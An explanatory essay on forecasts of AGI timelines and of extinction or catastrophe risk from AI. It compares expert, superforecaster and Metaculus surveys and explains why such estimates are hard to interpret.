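The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, surveys a regular panel of AI experts, as well as superforecasters, who have excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Under the report's demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the person.

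Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, defines general AI by lists of tests. "Weakly general" AI has to pass a conversation test, do well in a school mathematics exam and play an old video game, among other things. The "first general AI system" has to pass harder tests and assemble a model car. The table shows the forecasts from the site's question list on 26 July 2026 alongside those from the two surveys.

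| Who answered | When | What has to happen | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
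| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |

The panel's timing forecasts assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives this an 80% chance. Someone who held both this view and the median timing forecast would give only a 40% chance of it happening by 2050 (half of 80%), and would reach 50% around 2057.

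Under a looser definition, some researchers think AGI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed, while 52.4% thought AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough. With so few respondents, the first figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

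Reporting can also change the meaning of a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first presented as a 23% probability of rapid progress. It later corrected the description, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*. The expected share of panelists and the probability of rapid progress can be very different. If every expert were certain that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid", they would all be certain that most panelists would not.

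The panel's expectations for society give some support to gradualists. On average, experts gave the highest probability, 35%, to AI having an impact by 2040 like that of electricity, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor use. But they also gave 24% to an impact like that of agriculture and 11% to one like the rise of humans.

### The 2022 tournament

If experts disagree because one side knows something the other doesn't, discussion should reduce the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this between June and October 2022 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists. They worked in teams, explained their reasoning to one another and could win money for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

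The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, about eight times lower. "Extinction" meant a population below 5,000. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, discussion did not change minds on either side.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later, smaller project, held in April and May 2023, with 11 people sceptical of the danger, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned about it. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the project could examine why they disagreed but not how common each view is. The two groups still disagreed widely at the end, probably because their views depend on broad assumptions, such as how easily institutions adapt, that a few weeks of argument cannot settle.

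The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 of the tournament's short-term forecasting questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. This weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' low risk estimates because of their better forecasting records. It doesn't support the experts' higher estimates either, because skill at predicting the next three years may not carry over to predictions about 2100.

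### Too slow for the panel, too fast for *AI 2027*

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI's performance on tests. In the spring 2026 survey, the panel predicted the longest software task that an AI agent would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, so more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by December had already happened.

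The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If horizons kept doubling every four months, the 80% horizon would rise from 3.1 hours to eight in less than six months.

Mathematics may have produced a larger surprise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. Claude and Levent Alpöge had a computer-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by November 2026. Experts who gave 30% for the whole period to 2040 can hardly have expected a proof in 2026. However, one event cannot show that their estimate was bad, and the result might not count if the question required AI to work alone.

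These errors do not show that forecasts of AGI are equally wrong, because the panel's definition requires AI to do nearly all the non-physical work of almost every profession. A system could improve quickly at software and mathematics and still fall short of this definition because it improved more slowly at other work.

*AI 2027*, the scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, has erred in the opposite direction. It reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027, and real progress has so far been slower than it projected. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, said the team tried to describe what they thought most likely on the most important matters, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement. They also had to invent many details that were individually improbable. An error in the scenario's pace therefore counts against it more than an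 error in one of those details.

"Most likely" is ambiguous for a date. Someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other single year, and still think superintelligence will probably come later. A scenario can also be too fast by only a year or two. If the world moves at two-thirds of the scenario's pace, the 33 months from its publication in April 2025 to the end of 2027 become about 50, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029.

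The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, regularly updates its forecasts. One milestone it forecasts is when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the update for the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of AI time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They cited METR's revised measurements and the results of newer models.

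Small changes like these greatly affect such forecasts. Suppose the milestone requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, and the current horizon is 12 hours. The horizon would then have to double about 7.4 times, which would take 41 months at the old rate, 33 at Lifland's new one and 30 at Kokotajlo's. But nobody knows what horizon the milestone requires, or whether the trend will continue that long.

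### Why nobody can measure the odds of survival

Individual researchers give higher estimates than most surveys report. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". He added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* worded this more firmly, reporting that Hinton said there is a 10% chance.

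*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects other estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Christiano's 15% within three years is for a catastrophic loss of control, and Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% covers the period to 2070. These estimates can't be meaningfully averaged because they describe different events over different periods.

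Forecasts about superintelligence have no track record like a weather forecaster's, which people can check by counting how often it rains on the days she gives a 70% chance. Humanity's survival also provides very little evidence about which forecasts are right. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at 4% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. Their estimates imply a 66% and a 99% chance, respectively, that humanity survives for ten years, so surviving that long would favour the lower estimate by only about three to two.

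Respondents also select themselves, and nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited did not answer. If all of them would have said 1%, the mean for the whole group would be about 3% instead of 18%. Nothing suggests a difference that extreme, and in 2023 most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, but within each group, those who reply may still worry more than those who don't. Portfolio notes that the 2024 survey probably also included too few employees of the leading AI companies, which publish less than they once did.

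*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk had a median estimate of existential risk from AI in the 40–60% range beforehand. AI researchers had given 5% on nearly the same question in 2023. The event attracted people who already took the subject seriously, and respondents had to imagine AI development continuing unimpeded, so the result reveals little about what other people think.

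Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November 2026 and got a median answer of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agreed much more closely than researchers do, but they had probably learned from the same published surveys, so treating their answers as independent evidence would count those surveys twice.

Forecasts also depend on what people expect governments and companies to do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study led by MIT researchers, made part of this assumption explicit by asking 272 experts to judge 24 risks over five years, with and without practical, cost-effective precautions. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. With the precautions, only five stayed above 10%. "Catastrophe"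 here could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

Expert forecasts of AI risk vary with the assumed speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert also gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040.

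Most surveys leave respondents to make their own assumptions about policy. Suppose two experts agree that the risk from AI is 5% with strict international rules and 40% without them. One thinks such rules have an 80% chance of being adopted and reports a total risk of 12%. The other puts the chance at 20% and reports 33%. They disagree only about politics, but a survey that records just the totals would show them as disagreeing about how dangerous AI is.
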